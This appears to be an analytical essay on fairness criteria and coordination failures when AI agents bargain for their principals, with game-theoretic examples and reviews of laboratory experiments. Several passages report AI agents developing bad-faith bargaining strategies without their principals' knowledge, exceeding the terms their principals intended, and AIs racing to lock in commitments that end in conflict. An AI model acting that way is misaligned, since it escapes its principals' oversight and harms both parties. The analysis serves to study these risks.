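A stricter test, generalised Lorenz dominance, compares the smaller payoff and the total. An outcome fails if another is at least as good on both and better on one. The test combines impartiality with the idea that a more unequal division of the same total is never an improvement. Y fails this test too, as do the 9.99 division and, when the coin is available, (3, 2). B and S still pass because S does better on the smaller payoff and B does better on the total.

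A demand for Y every time fails both tests, but a demand for Y some of the time can pass one. If the agents share a coin that selects X with probability p and Y otherwise, the companies' expected payoffs are 1 + 14p and 11 − p. The egalitarian rule equalises these at p = 2/3, where each company gets about 10.33. The second company could therefore use an established impartial rule to justify asking for Y in one round out of three. Any larger share of Y fails both tests.

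### Comparing the companies' payoffs

Like the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, the swap test needs payoffs in comparable units, because it compares the first company's 15 with the second's 11. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025), a paper on social choice, similarly argues that the usual axiom of impartiality is too strong when there is no basis for comparing people's well-being.

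To test how much this result depends on the units, we can multiply the first company's payoffs by a positive number s. X then gives (15s, 10) and Y gives (s, 11). Swapping the two payoffs in Y gives (11, s), which X beats if 15s ≥ 11 and 10 ≥ s. The case against Y therefore holds for every s from 11/15 to 10. The table shows what happens inside and outside that range when the agents choose between the two plans without flipping a coin.

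| s | X | Y | Swap test on Y | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.75, 10 | 0.05, 11 | Passes | Y | X | X |
| 1/2 | 7.5, 10 | 0.5, 11 | Passes | X | X | X |
| 1 | 15, 10 | 1, 11 | Fails | X | X | X |
| 20 | 300, 10 | 20, 11 | Passes | X | Y | X |

When s is below 1/14, the first company's loss of 14 units under Y counts for less than the second company's gain of 1, so the utilitarian rule favours Y. When s is above 10, Y has a higher minimum payoff than X, so the egalitarian rule favours Y however much the first company loses. Between 1/14 and 11/15, Y passes the weaker test only because it contains the largest payoff, and an impartial function would have to favour the better-off company to rank Y first. The stricter test excludes such functions and rejects Y for every s from 1/14 to 10.

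With the disagreement point at zero, the Nash rule compares 150s with 11s and favours X at every s. These products also determine how wide the range of s is over which Y fails the swap test. Suppose two Pareto-optimal plans pay (a, b) and (a′, b′), all positive, and the first has the larger product. The second plan fails the swap test when s lies between b′/a and b/a′. The ratio of those limits is ab/(a′b′), which for X and Y is 150/11, or about 13.6. The larger this ratio is, the more two companies can disagree about s and still agree that the second plan fails.

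For B and S, both products are 4, so the range contains only s = 1/2. At that scale the game is symmetric, so neither plan beats the other. No choice of units makes either plan in the running example unreasonable.

Mariotti proves that the Nash rule is the only one that does not depend on the units of payoff and never selects an outcome that fails the swap test. If a unit-free rule selected an outcome with a smaller product than another available one, some rescaling would make the selected outcome fail the test, but the rule would still have to select it. The result also holds for finite lists of outcomes without lotteries, which matters for agents that have no shared source of randomness. Anbarci describes the test as a commonly accepted criterion of impartiality and shows that a weaker version of it still singles out the Nash rule.

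The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not always meet the standard, although Stastny and colleagues list it as impartial. In Mariotti's example, the parties can choose any lottery over no deal and three deals worth (0, 1), (0.625, 1) and (1.125, 0). The rule selects about (0.78, 0.69). The parties could also have had (0.725, 0.8), and swapping those two payoffs gives (0.8, 0.725), which is better for both than the rule's choice. This can happen because the rule divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could have had. It treats the parties alike if they trade places in every outcome, but not if they trade payoffs in only one. The claim that no impartial welfare function would recommend Y therefore needs to be limited to functions that score outcomes by their payoffs alone.

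The companies can agree that Y fails without agreeing on s. If one believes that a unit of payoff is worth the same to both, and the other that it is worth five times as much to the first company, both beliefs are inside the range. Sen (1970) observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that people often make judgments of this intermediate kind, which need some comparison of welfare between people but not an exact one.

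### Claims that impartial functions leave out

An impartial welfare function depends only on how much each company gets, not on how the payoffs came about. The second company may think it deserves more because it owns the assets, contributed more or needs the money. A rule such as "whoever owns the equipment decides how to use it" doesn't name either company and would apply in the same way if the companies traded places along with their property. Most people would call that rule impartial, but it isn't in the technical sense, because it can give (1, 11) and (11, 1) different scores. Mariotti acknowledges this limitation and defends the Nash rule as a standard of fairness only for disputes that an arbitrator can settle using information about payoffs alone.

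Some of these claims are objections to how the payoffs were calculated. Suppose the second company spent 10 developing the project's technology before the talks began. Counting that cost, X gives (15, 0) and Y gives (1, 1), so Y passes both tests and the egalitarian rule favours it. The first company can reply that the money is gone whether or not they make a deal, so the gains from agreement are still 15 and 10 under X. The companies then disagree over whether to measure gains from today or from before the investment, which the swap test cannot settle.

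Other claims require giving the parties different weights. Suppes describes a principle of social weights, in which an administrator multiplies each person's share by a number reflecting need or merit, then adds the results. For Y to win, the second company's weight must be more than 14 times the first's. This is the same threshold as s = 1/14, because weighting the first company by s is the same as multiplying its payoffs by s. The second company could therefore present a claim about merit as a claim about units, and no one could tell from the score which it was.

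The Nash rule has a weighted version too. It maximises

(V₁ − d₁)^α (V₂ − d₂)^(1 − α),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the first company's weight. With equal weights it gives the ordinary Nash outcome. It ranks Y above X only if α is below about 0.034, so the second company's weight must be about 28 times the first's. In the running example, much smaller differences in weight matter. If the companies share a coin, the weighted rule selects B with probability 3α − 1 for any α between 1/3 and 2/3, so a first company with a weight of 0.6 would get B 80% of the time instead of half the time.

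Weights like these can justify almost any Pareto-optimal outcome, so finding one that supports Y proves little. The size of the weight is more informative, because the second company has to explain why it should count 28 times as much.

Weights can also describe power. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of ten euros. A legal fight would waste seven and leave one sibling with two euros and the other with one. Both would accept a partial agreement that guarantees them those amounts and leaves seven euros in dispute. A fight over the seven would again give the stronger sibling twice as much as the weaker, so they extend the agreement in the same proportion until they have divided all the money, 6.67 to 3.33. The ordinary Nash rule would give 5.5 and 4.5, but the weighted rule reproduces the siblings' division with weights of 2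 to 1. The weighted rule then predicts what the siblings will do, but it doesn't show whether the stronger one deserves the extra money.

Power can also affect the result through the disagreement point. If the second company could earn 9.5 without any deal, its gains would be only 0.5 under X and 1.5 under Y, while the first company's would still be 15 and 1. Y no longer fails the swap test when the test is applied to gains, and the egalitarian rule favours Y. Mariotti notes that Sen discussed situations in which the disagreement point should have no bearing on justice. This may be such a situation if a company is strong only because it can easily walk away.

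### Whose payoffs count

These comparisons cover only the two firms, so they miss the harm that collusion can do to others. Esteban and Sákovics note that two identical firms in their model would each agree to produce half of what a monopolist would, which is best "for them". Suppose the market price is 12 minus the total quantity sold, and production costs nothing. If the firms compete by choosing quantities separately, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they restrict output to 3 each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. Every impartial function that respects Pareto improvements ranks (18, 18) above (16, 16), so the cartel is reasonable if only the firms count.

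Buyers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. The cartel reduces this gain from 32 to 18 and the total for everyone from 64 to 54, so competition is better under the utilitarian rule once buyers are counted. Under the egalitarian rule, the result depends on whether the buyers count as one party or many. If they count as one, the cartel is better, because it gives the buyers and each firm 18, while competition would leave each firm with only 16. If they count as a hundred people with equal shares, competition is better, because each buyer gets 0.32 instead of 0.18. The same problem arises for the companies, since a payoff of 15 may go to one owner or to thousands of shareholders.

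Effects on outsiders can also change the verdict on Y. Suppose X pollutes a town that would gain 20 under Y and nothing under X. The payoffs for the two companies and the town are then (15, 10, 0) under X and (1, 11, 20) under Y. Sorted from lowest to highest, they are 0, 10 and 15 under X and 1, 11 and 20 under Y. Y is higher in every position, so X now fails the swap test. If the second company insisted on Y for the town's sake, every impartial welfare function would rank its choice above X.

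### Making the charge in a real dispute

If the first company shows that Y fails, the second has to say what is wrong with the comparison. It may claim that the units are misleading, that it has a special entitlement or that the plan affects other people. Most of these claims involve a number that the first company can question, such as a weight of 28 to 1 or an outside option worth more than 9. Without such a claim, the second company's only argument for Y is that it wants the extra 1, and the first company can argue for X in the same way with 14 at stake.

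Misreported payoffs can also change the result. If the second company overstates its own payoffs by 40%, the reported payoffs are (15, 14) for X and (1, 15.4) for Y. Y then passes the swap test because it contains the largest payoff. The company would have to overstate its payoffs more than fourteenfold for Y to pass the stricter test. An agent that screens out unreasonable proposals should therefore use the stricter test, which compares the smaller payoff and the total.

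A failed test doesn't prove bad faith. If the second company mistakenly believed that Y gave the first company 10.5 instead of 1, Y would pass both tests on the second company's figures, and the right response would be to share information. A failed test also doesn't force anyone to change plans. Stastny and colleagues treat it as a minimal assumption that principals will be reasonable, because principals know that insisting on such equilibria risks a failure to coordinate. In this game, the second company would lose 11 from that failure and the first only 1, compared with what each would get from Y. But if the second company is confident that the first will accept Y rather than lose that 1, it may insist on Y even while accepting that the plan is unfair.

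## Why a principal might insist on its own equilibrium

Stastny and colleagues assume that the second company will not insist on Y if it is aware of the risk of failure, but this requires several other things to be true.

- The company itself decides what its agent will insist on.
- It can tell that its demand is unreasonable, which takes a fair idea of the first company's payoffs and an unbiased view of its own claims.
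- It expects the first company to refuse often enough to make the demand a losing bet.
- It has no means of making the first company give in.
- It isn't trying to influence later deals.

Being aware of the risk doesn't guarantee any of these. It also can't explain why principals would drop unreasonable demands in particular, because a mismatch yields a payoff of zero whichever plan caused it. A company that insists on B or S in the running example runs the same risk, and Stastny and colleagues expect principals to clash there. The assumption therefore needs a reason why unreasonable demands yield lower payoffs than defensible ones.

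### When holding out pays

Suppose the second company can get 10 for certain by agreeing to X. If it holds out for Y and the first company gives in with probability q, its expected payoff is 11q, which is more than 10 only if q is above 10/11, or about 91%. In the running example, the first company expects 4q from holding out for B and gets 2 from accepting S, while the second expects 2q from holding out for S and gets 1 from accepting B. Each does better by holding out only if the other gives in with probability above 1/2.

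These thresholds assume that when one company gives way, the other is still holding to its preferred plan. If both agents must choose at the same moment, giving way is risky too, because both may do it and mismatch. The second company then compares 11q with 10(1 − q), which lowers its threshold to 10/21 (about 48%). In the running example the threshold drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Insisting therefore becomes more attractive in both games, but insisting on Y still requires better odds.

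If the agents meet repeatedly, a company can sacrifice some rounds to win the later ones. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A company that holds out for n rounds earns nothing in them and then gets its own plan for good. This beats accepting the other plan now if

δⁿ > (payoff from the other plan) / (payoff from its own plan).

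The last column of the table uses δ = 0.99.

| Who holds out | Own plan pays | Other plan pays | Chance of winning needed | Longest standoff that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company, for B over S | 4 | 2 | Above 1/2 | 68 rounds |
| Second company, for S over B | 2 | 1 | Above 1/2 | 68 rounds |
| Second company, for Y over X | 11 | 10 | Above 10/11 | 9 rounds |
| First company, for X over Y | 15 | 1 | Above 1/15 | 269 rounds |

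In these games, a dispute between two defensible plans can justify a standoff more than seven times as long as a demand for Y can. The gap remains when the companies are less patient. At δ = 0.9, the running example still justifies losing six rounds, while the demand for Y doesn't justify losing even one. Principals who are reasonable in the sense of Stastny and colleagues may therefore have more reason to fight for a long time than those who are not.

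*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, by Torges, applies similar reasoning to AI developers who need to choose compatible designs. If they release improved versions one after another, each has a reason to insist on the arrangement it prefers, because failing to coordinate now may persuade the other to accept that arrangement later. Torges considers coordination close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, because the follower can then see the leader's choice and its best option is to match it.

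The thresholds don't depend on the units of payoff, because each company compares only its own payoffs. If the two companies are equally patient, the one whose plan has the larger product of payoffs can hold out longer and still gain by it, because 15/1 is greater than 11/10 exactly when 15 × 10 is greater than 1 × 11. A plan that beats another on the swap test always has the larger product too. So if a company's plan loses that test to the other side's plan, an equally patient counterpart can always hold out longer.

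An unreasonable demand can still be a good bet when the reasonable plan offers little to the company making it. Suppose X paid (15, 2) instead of (15, 10). Y would still fail the swap test, but the second company would need only a 2/11 chance of winning and could profit from a standoff of up to 169 rounds.

The limits in the table also apply only to a standoff planned from the start. Lost rounds cannot be recovered, so after nine of them the second company faces the same calculation again. If it believes the first company is about to give in, it should carry on. Two companies that each keep expecting the other to yield soon can go on losing money long after their losses exceed what winning could repay.

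### Binding oneself first

A principal that doubts its counterpart will yield may be able to make yielding more likely. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of its own freedom. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he can truthfully say he won't do it, and the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

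The second company could do the same by signing a contract to pay a bank 11 if its agent ever adopts X. X would then leave it with −1, so it would rather have no deal, and the first company must choose between accepting Y for 1 and getting nothing. Schelling also noticed that such contracts are vulnerable because the first company can offer the bank a small fee to cancel, and warn that it will otherwise accept Y, which would leave the bank with nothing. The contract works best if the bank is hard to reach or has a reputation for never renegotiating.

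A principal can also commit itself by sending an agent. Schelling's buyer might be an employee whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. AI agents often work under such limits. According to Reid and colleagues, Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters, although humans still negotiate for the suppliers. A trained policy that nobody can alter during the talks would bind its principal even more tightly.

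But Schelling's tactic only works if the other side can see the commitment. Otherwise the principal has given up flexibility without gaining anything. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation normally can't inspect the design, configuration or running state of another organisation's agent. The second company's agent can announce that it is unable to accept X, but so could an agent with no such limit. The first company may also suspect that someone at the second can change the instructions in a few minutes, and wait for them to do so. For now, a hidden limit in an AI agent is more likely to cause a breakdown than to win a concession. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that future AIs might make commitments credible by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

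Reputation can take the place of a contract. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist, because giving in once would weaken it in every later case. Suppose the second company expects to meet many firms like the first. If insisting on Y loses it one deal, it gives up 10 and then gains 1 from each later firm that yields as a result, so it needs more than ten such firms to come out ahead. In the running example, a company that insists on B loses 2 and then gains 2 from each later counterpart that yields, so it comes out ahead after two. Both calculations assume that later counterparts learn what happened, which confidential negotiations prevent.

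### Races to commit

Both companies can use these tactics, which gives each a reason to move first. Schelling imagined people who bargain by letter and whose signed offers are binding. If two incompatible offers cross in the post, there is no sale, even though both writers would have preferred a sale. In DiGiovanni's AI version, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the demands add up to 120%.

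How much of this risk a company should accept depends on the payoffs. Let c be the chance that the first company has already bound itself to X. If the second company commits to Y, its expected payoff is 11(1 − c), which beats settling for X only if c is below 1/11. In the running example, committing to one's own plan is better whenever c is below 1/2, so two companies could each put the chance of a crossed commitment at 40%, commit anyway, and end up with nothing.

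Kokotajlo (2019) generalised the danger in *The Commitment Races problem*, which considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. What an agent knew when it committed therefore matters more than when it committed. Once it learns of the other's commitment, it will adapt to it, so it is under pressure to commit before learning more, and to make its most consequential decisions when it understands the situation least.

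In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash rule allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Years later they meet and go to war. Such a conflict could arise from a small difference between the rules. In the earlier example of a supplier who can handle at most half of the projects, the two rules differ by about 0.43 for the first company and 0.21 for the second. If each agent enforces the rule that favours its own company, each will treat the other's normal request as bullying, and both companies could lose everything.

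One objection is that people rarely ruin each other this way. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program can alter its own code, and that AIs may also find it easier to prove what they have done. Another objection is that an intelligent system would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that the race rewards committing before thinking that far ahead, but does not claim to be certain that the problem is big.

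Another objection is that a commitment has no effect on a counterpart that never learns of it, so an agent could refuse to look. If both agents refuse, neither gains by committing early, but they still have to pick the same plan and now know less about each other. Schelling saw that being unreachable can also be an aggressive tactic, since messages can't deter a party that can't receive them.

### Refusing unfair offers

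Committing first helps an agent only if the other gives in, so an agent could make a habit of refusing excessive demands, though not necessarily every time. Suppose two agents are dividing ten dollars, and one considers five each to be fair but the other demands six. If the first agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the second gets slightly less than five dollars on average. The second agent would have done better to ask for half, however early it committed.

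In the lopsided game, the first company could accept Y slightly less than ten times in eleven. The second company would then expect less than 10 from insisting on Y, so it would do better with X. If the second company insisted anyway, the first would lose only about 9% of what Y offers it.

The second company could try the same policy with Y as its standard of fairness. The first company gets 15 from X and 1 from Y, so the second would have to accept X less than one time in fifteen to make X worth less to the first company than Y. The second company would then give up over 93% of what X offers it. Refusal therefore loses a company much more when it is used to make an unreasonable demand than when it is used to resist one.

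The running example lacks this asymmetry. The second company has to refuse B more than half the time if it considers S fair, and the first has to refuse S just as often if it considers B fair. When one side keeps demanding its own plan, more than half of their meetings fail. Fewer fail if the refusing side holds a more moderate standard. A second company that thought the plan should be chosen by a fair coin would have to refuse B only slightly more than one time in four, because B gives the first company 4 and the coin gives it an average of 3.

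Torges describes several ways AI systems might acquire the habit of refusing. A training process resembling evolution could favour it because it makes an agent harder to exploit, a system could copy it from people, or its overseers could build it in. The habit deters only those who can still respond to it. If the second company fixed its agent's demand before learning how the first company's agent behaves, the refusals will cost both companies money without changing that demand.

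Some researchers expect advanced agents to work this out and avoid commitment races altogether. The arithmetic supports that expectation when the agents share a standard of fairness, or when one side's demand is unreasonable. The support is weaker when each agent sincerely considers the other's demand excessive, because both will then refuse in self-defence.

### Self-serving judgments and missing information

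All these calculations assume that a principal can judge its own demand accurately. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998) tested how well people do this in a simulated lawsuit. Ninety-eight MBA students negotiated in pairs, as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and had 30 minutes to settle. Each side lost $5,000 in fees for every five minutes without a deal, and a judge's ruling would decide the case if they failed. The results counted towards their course grades.

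Before negotiating, each student predicted what the judge would award. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that failed to settle. The students knew exactly what delay would cost, but 35% of the pairs in the ordinary version still failed to settle.

In the other version, the researchers asked each student to list the weaknesses in their own case first, and only 4% of pairs failed. The samples were small (9 failures in 26 pairs compared with 1 in 23), and some students may have softened their positions because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The gap between the predictions also shrank, from $21,783 to $4,676, as one would expect if the exercise had corrected a biased judgment.

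In an earlier experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, simply telling people about the bias reduced neither the bias nor the number of failures. They expected the other side to be biased and thought themselves immune. This result most weakens the argument of Stastny and colleagues, because a principal may likewise understand that unreasonable demands cause breakdowns and conclude that the other company should stop making them.

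Experience and professional distance may not reduce this bias much. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports the same bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and traces it to selective evaluation of information. *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure* (Stark and Milyavsky) notes that lawyers and law students tend to make self-serving judgments of fairness even when they only represent a party. Employees who write an agent's instructions are in a similar position. In a dispute over whether earlier development costs should count, each company's staff may find their own answer obvious. Listing the weak points of the company's case before setting the agent's limits would be an easy precaution, though the experiment did not test it with AI agents.

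A principal may also not know what the counterpart stands to gain. Stastny and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, but concede that this may be unrealistic because parties have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. Some kinds of uncertainty should discourage a principal from insisting. For example, if there is more than a 1/11 chance that the first company has an alternative worth more than 1, demanding Y is a losing bet, even if the first company always takes its best option.

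Uncertainty about the other company's payoffs also prolongs a dispute. Suppose X paid the second company 5 instead of 10, but the first company had no way to check. With δ = 0.99, it would be worthwhile for the second company to hold out for Y for up to 78 rounds instead of 9. If it refused X for twenty rounds, that would be good evidence that it was telling the truth about earning only 5, because a company that earned 10 from X would have had little reason to plan so long a standoff. But both companies would lose twenty rounds of profit, and a trusted audit might have established the same fact in advance.

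### Insistence that no principal chose

The second company's agent could also insist on Y without the company having decided that it should. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while working. An agent told to get the best possible terms might see that 11 is the highest payoff available to its company and hold out for it. The company may have meant the best terms it could get without endangering the deal. A numerical limit can go wrong in the same way. If a manager enters 10.5 as the minimum acceptable payoff, intending it as an opening position, the agent will reject X every time.

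Reid and colleagues warn that an agent can develop a bargaining strategy during a negotiation without its principal specifying it or knowing about it, even if the principal has promised to deal fairly. They point to trading and investment simulations in which agents bargained in bad faith. Human negotiators usually know their firm's standards of conduct and could lose their jobs for breaking them, whereas an AI agent has only the standards it was given, may weigh them badly against its other instructions, and faces no real penalty for breaking them. Repeated dealings can make the problem worse because they favour strategies that extract more from counterparts, whether or not the principals approve.

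An agent can also err by giving way too easily. Reid and colleagues describe a conformity bias in language models, which developers train to be agreeable and which tend to defer to an apparent consensus. They expect this bias to extend to dealings with other organisations' agents. A company whose agent gives way too easily loses money and makes insistence more profitable for everyone else. If more than ten in eleven of the agents the second company meets will accept Y, demanding Y has the higher expected payoff, and an agent that learns from its results will learn to demand it.

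Reid and colleagues recommend, as one safeguard, having a person approve irreversible or high-value transactions. This would catch an agent about to accept a bad deal, but an agent that insists on Y and fails has no deal to submit for approval. The second company would have to review failed negotiations to find out that its agent has been turning down 10 in pursuit of 11.

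## Experiments with people who hold different norms

In laboratory experiments, two people often fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. In some experiments they disagree only because their interests conflict, while in others they also have grounds to disagree about what is fair.

### Obvious choices and conflicting interests

Schelling argued that people can coordinate without talking if one option, a focal point, stands out to all of them. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested whether this still works when the players prefer different options. According to the study's web appendix, they paired students anonymously within a class and asked each to choose X or Y. A pair earned money only if both chose the same letter. In one version, either match paid each player $5. In another, matching on X paid the first player $5 and the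 second $6, and matching on Y reversed the amounts.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran a similar test in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* with 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student played once and chose A or B. The table shows how many players chose the first letter and how likely two randomly drawn players were to match. The figures for the earlier study come from a survey by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

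| Study | Payoffs from a match | Chose first letter | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues | $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| | $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| | $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| | $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £0.50 each | 85% | 75% |
| | £5 each | 83% | 72% |
| | £15 each | 98% | 96% |
| | £0.50 and £0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| | £5 and £6 | 46% | 50% |
| | £15 and £18 | 50% | 50% |

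A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make coordination worse than chance. Higher stakes improved coordination when payoffs were equal but had no effect when they were unequal.

Players failed to coordinate for opposite reasons depending on the payoffs. With payoffs of $5 and $6, 61% of those who stood to gain more from X chose it, compared with 33% of those who stood to gain less, so mismatches typically occurred because both players insisted on the option that paid them more. Judging from the figures, with payoffs of $5 and $5.10, only about a quarter of the players who stood to gain more from X chose it, compared with about three quarters of the others. Many of those pairs failed because both players gave way.

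These results concern only conflicting interests, because neither player had a claim to the extra money and no principle of fairness favoured one letter over the other. A variant that Isoni and colleagues call the pizza night game shows that conflict reduces matching more than inequality does. Both options pay the same player more, by as much as 17 to 4, so the players have no conflict over which to choose. Pairs matched less often than with equal payoffs, but more often than when each player preferred a different option.

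Labels work better when they suggest who should get what. In another experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players claimed discs on a shared screen and earned nothing if both claimed the same one. With discs worth 6 and 5, over three quarters of players claimed the disc nearer their own base. Pairs earned 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when neither disc was clearly nearer to either player. With discs worth 10 and 1, nearness raised pairs' earnings only from 35% to 37%.

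Giving the players different roles can be more effective. Cooper and colleagues used a game in which each player's favourite outcome gave that player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs reached the first player's favourite 19% of the time when they chose simultaneously. This rose to 62% when the first player moved first, even though the second couldn't see the move. It rose to 96% when only the first player could send a non-binding message, which prevented competing announcements.

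Evidence suggests that people from different countries respond to different cues. Jackson and Xing had Americans and Indians choose among three colours, one of which paid both players equally while each of the others favoured one player. When the researchers highlighted an unequal option, Indians were more likely than Americans to choose it. Americans responded more when the researchers highlighted the equal option. In a study by Holm, Swedish men and women both held out for their preferred outcome more often when playing against a woman, but in an American sample only the women did.

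### Disagreement about fair shares

Two standards of equality can also conflict. Roth and Murnighan had pairs divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. If the prizes were $20 and $5, for example, an equal split of the tickets would give the players expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while a 20:80 split would give each $4. Isoni and colleagues report that agreements stayed close to 50:50 unless the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes, in which case they moved towards equal expected winnings. Each standard favours one of the players, so this experiment combines a disagreement about norms with a conflict of interest.

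In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl questioned 225 students about a three-player public goods game. The students had no stake in the outcome, to keep personal interest out of their answers. In the basic version, each player has 20 points and decides how many to put into a common fund, which pays every member 0.5 points for each point contributed. The contributor loses 0.5 points on each point contributed, but the group's total rises by 0.5. In a second version, one member receives 0.75 points for each point contributed instead of 0.5.

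When all members benefited equally, 59% of the students thought it fair for everyone to contribute the maximum, but only 31% did when one member benefited more. Reuben and Riedl then asked what two members should give if the third held back. With equal benefits, 74% of answers called for equal contributions. With unequal benefits, the students disagreed, and only about norms: 29% of answers equalised earnings, 24% matched contributions to benefits, 16% made contributions equal and 31% fitted none of the rules considered.

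Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012), in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, studied what happens when people act on such views. They gave 92 students in Leipzig a text to study at home, then paid them €1 for each correct answer in a 20-question quiz. Each pair of students had their earnings put into a common pot, which they divided in an ultimatum game. In this game, the proposer offers a division and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Every student stated in advance what they would offer and accept for each score their partner could have on the quiz.

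Among proposers, 54% divided the pot roughly equally regardless of the scores, and 39% followed the scores. Among responders, 52% applied the equal-split rule, 25% followed the scores, and 20% would accept very little. Only 3% in each role switched to whichever rule favored them, so self-serving judgments of fairness do not explain most of the disagreement here.

Winter and colleagues then compared the answers of 70 students who followed one of the two norms, pairing them in every possible way. Offers failed in 39% of pairings with different norms and 32% of pairings with the same norm. The gap came from proposers who favoured equal division, whose offers failed 44% of the time with responders who favoured proportional division and 31% of the time with responders who shared their view. For proposers who favoured proportional division, the responder's norm made almost no difference. The pairs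 that actually played gave similar results, though with more uncertainty.

The researchers' model helps explain why different norms do not always prevent a deal. Let N be the amount that a player's norm assigns to that player, and k the weight that the player gives to the norm relative to money. The least the player will accept is

kN / (1 + k).

Suppose the proposer earned €18 in the quiz and the responder earned €2. The proposer thinks €18 of the €20 is fair, while the responder thinks €10 is. If k is 2 for both, their minimum shares are €12 and €6.67, so they can agree on a division. If k is 4, the minimum shares are €14.40 and €8, and no division satisfies both. Two players with the same norm make claims that add up to exactly €20, so some division always gives both their minimum shares. They can still fail to agree if the proposer underestimates how strongly the responder holds the norm.

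### Punishment and retaliation

People with different norms may also try to enforce them. Reuben and Riedl had 210 other students play versions of the public goods game for ten rounds. In groups that could not punish, contributions fell over time. In the other groups, a player could spend a point to deduct three from another member, and contributions held up. In 17 of these 43 groups, every member contributed the maximum in at least half of the rounds. The share of groups that did so was about the same for equal and unequal groups, so conflicting views of fairness did not rule out full cooperation.

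When one member benefited more and the group fell short of full contributions, the pattern of punishment suggested that members disagreed about how much each should give. The member who benefited more seemed to enforce equal contributions, while the others seemed to expect that member to give twice as much as they did. This evidence is weak, because the difference largely disappeared when Reuben and Riedl included the groups that cooperated fully. *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment* found that punishment raised contributions when players started with equal amounts, but not when they started with unequal amounts.

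Players in the experiment by Reuben and Riedl did not learn who had punished them. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflicts and feuds*, studied a game in which players could retaliate. They compared groups whose members benefited equally with groups whose members benefited unequally. In the unequal groups, several contribution rules were plausible, and punishment was about three times as likely to start a feud (a chain of mutual retaliation). Members of these groups still contributed, but the feuds cost them everything they gained from the extra cooperation.

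Unequal benefits change people's interests as well as their norms, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the feuds. In *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) separated them by giving every group unequal benefits and varying only the disagreement. They first asked participants what each member should contribute, then sorted them into groups that agreed or disagreed. The project's data record, *Normative Disagreement and Public Good Provision in (Changing) Groups*, lists 192 participants in 64 groups. Disagreement did not reduce contributions in the newly formed groups, whose members mostly tolerated each other's views.

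Disagreement caused more friction once groups had played together for ten rounds. *Cooperation between newcomers and incumbents* describes how the Utrecht researchers then replaced one member of each group. When the newcomer disagreed with the two remaining members, the group punished more at first and took longer to form a shared norm. Contributions still did not fall, because the newcomers adapted to the incumbents' standards.

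### Talking before or after punishment

Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020), in *Covenants before the swords*, tested whether communication could prevent feuds. They had 204 students in Tilburg and Abu Dhabi play 20 rounds in groups of four. Each member had 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a common fund paid 0.6 to two members and 0.3 to the other two. The two who did best in a word-coding task received the higher rate, so they had some claim to it.

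If everyone contributed all 20 tokens, the members with the higher rate got 48 each and the others got 24, for a total of 144. If the members with the lower rate contributed only 5, all four got 30, for a total of 120. As in the running example, the utilitarian rule favours the larger total and the egalitarian rule favours the equal division.

In 16 groups, members could chat at intervals during the first ten rounds, and in 18 other groups, during the last ten. Members of both sets could punish throughout, and could respond to punishment with more punishment repeatedly within a round. Another 17 groups could chat throughout but never punish.

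| | Early chat | Late chat |
|---|---|---|
| Points deducted by each member per round, rounds 1–10 | 0.68 | 5.42 |
| Points deducted by each member per round, rounds 11–20 | 0.34 | 3.20 |
| Feuds, rounds 1–10 | 6 | 29 |
| Feuds, rounds 11–20 | 0 | 11 |

Early chat led to an agreement on contributions in 87% of cases. Groups with an agreement punished 95% less than groups without one. The gap was nearly as large in the first three rounds, before any feud could have affected the chat. However, people who find it easy to agree may also be less inclined to punish.

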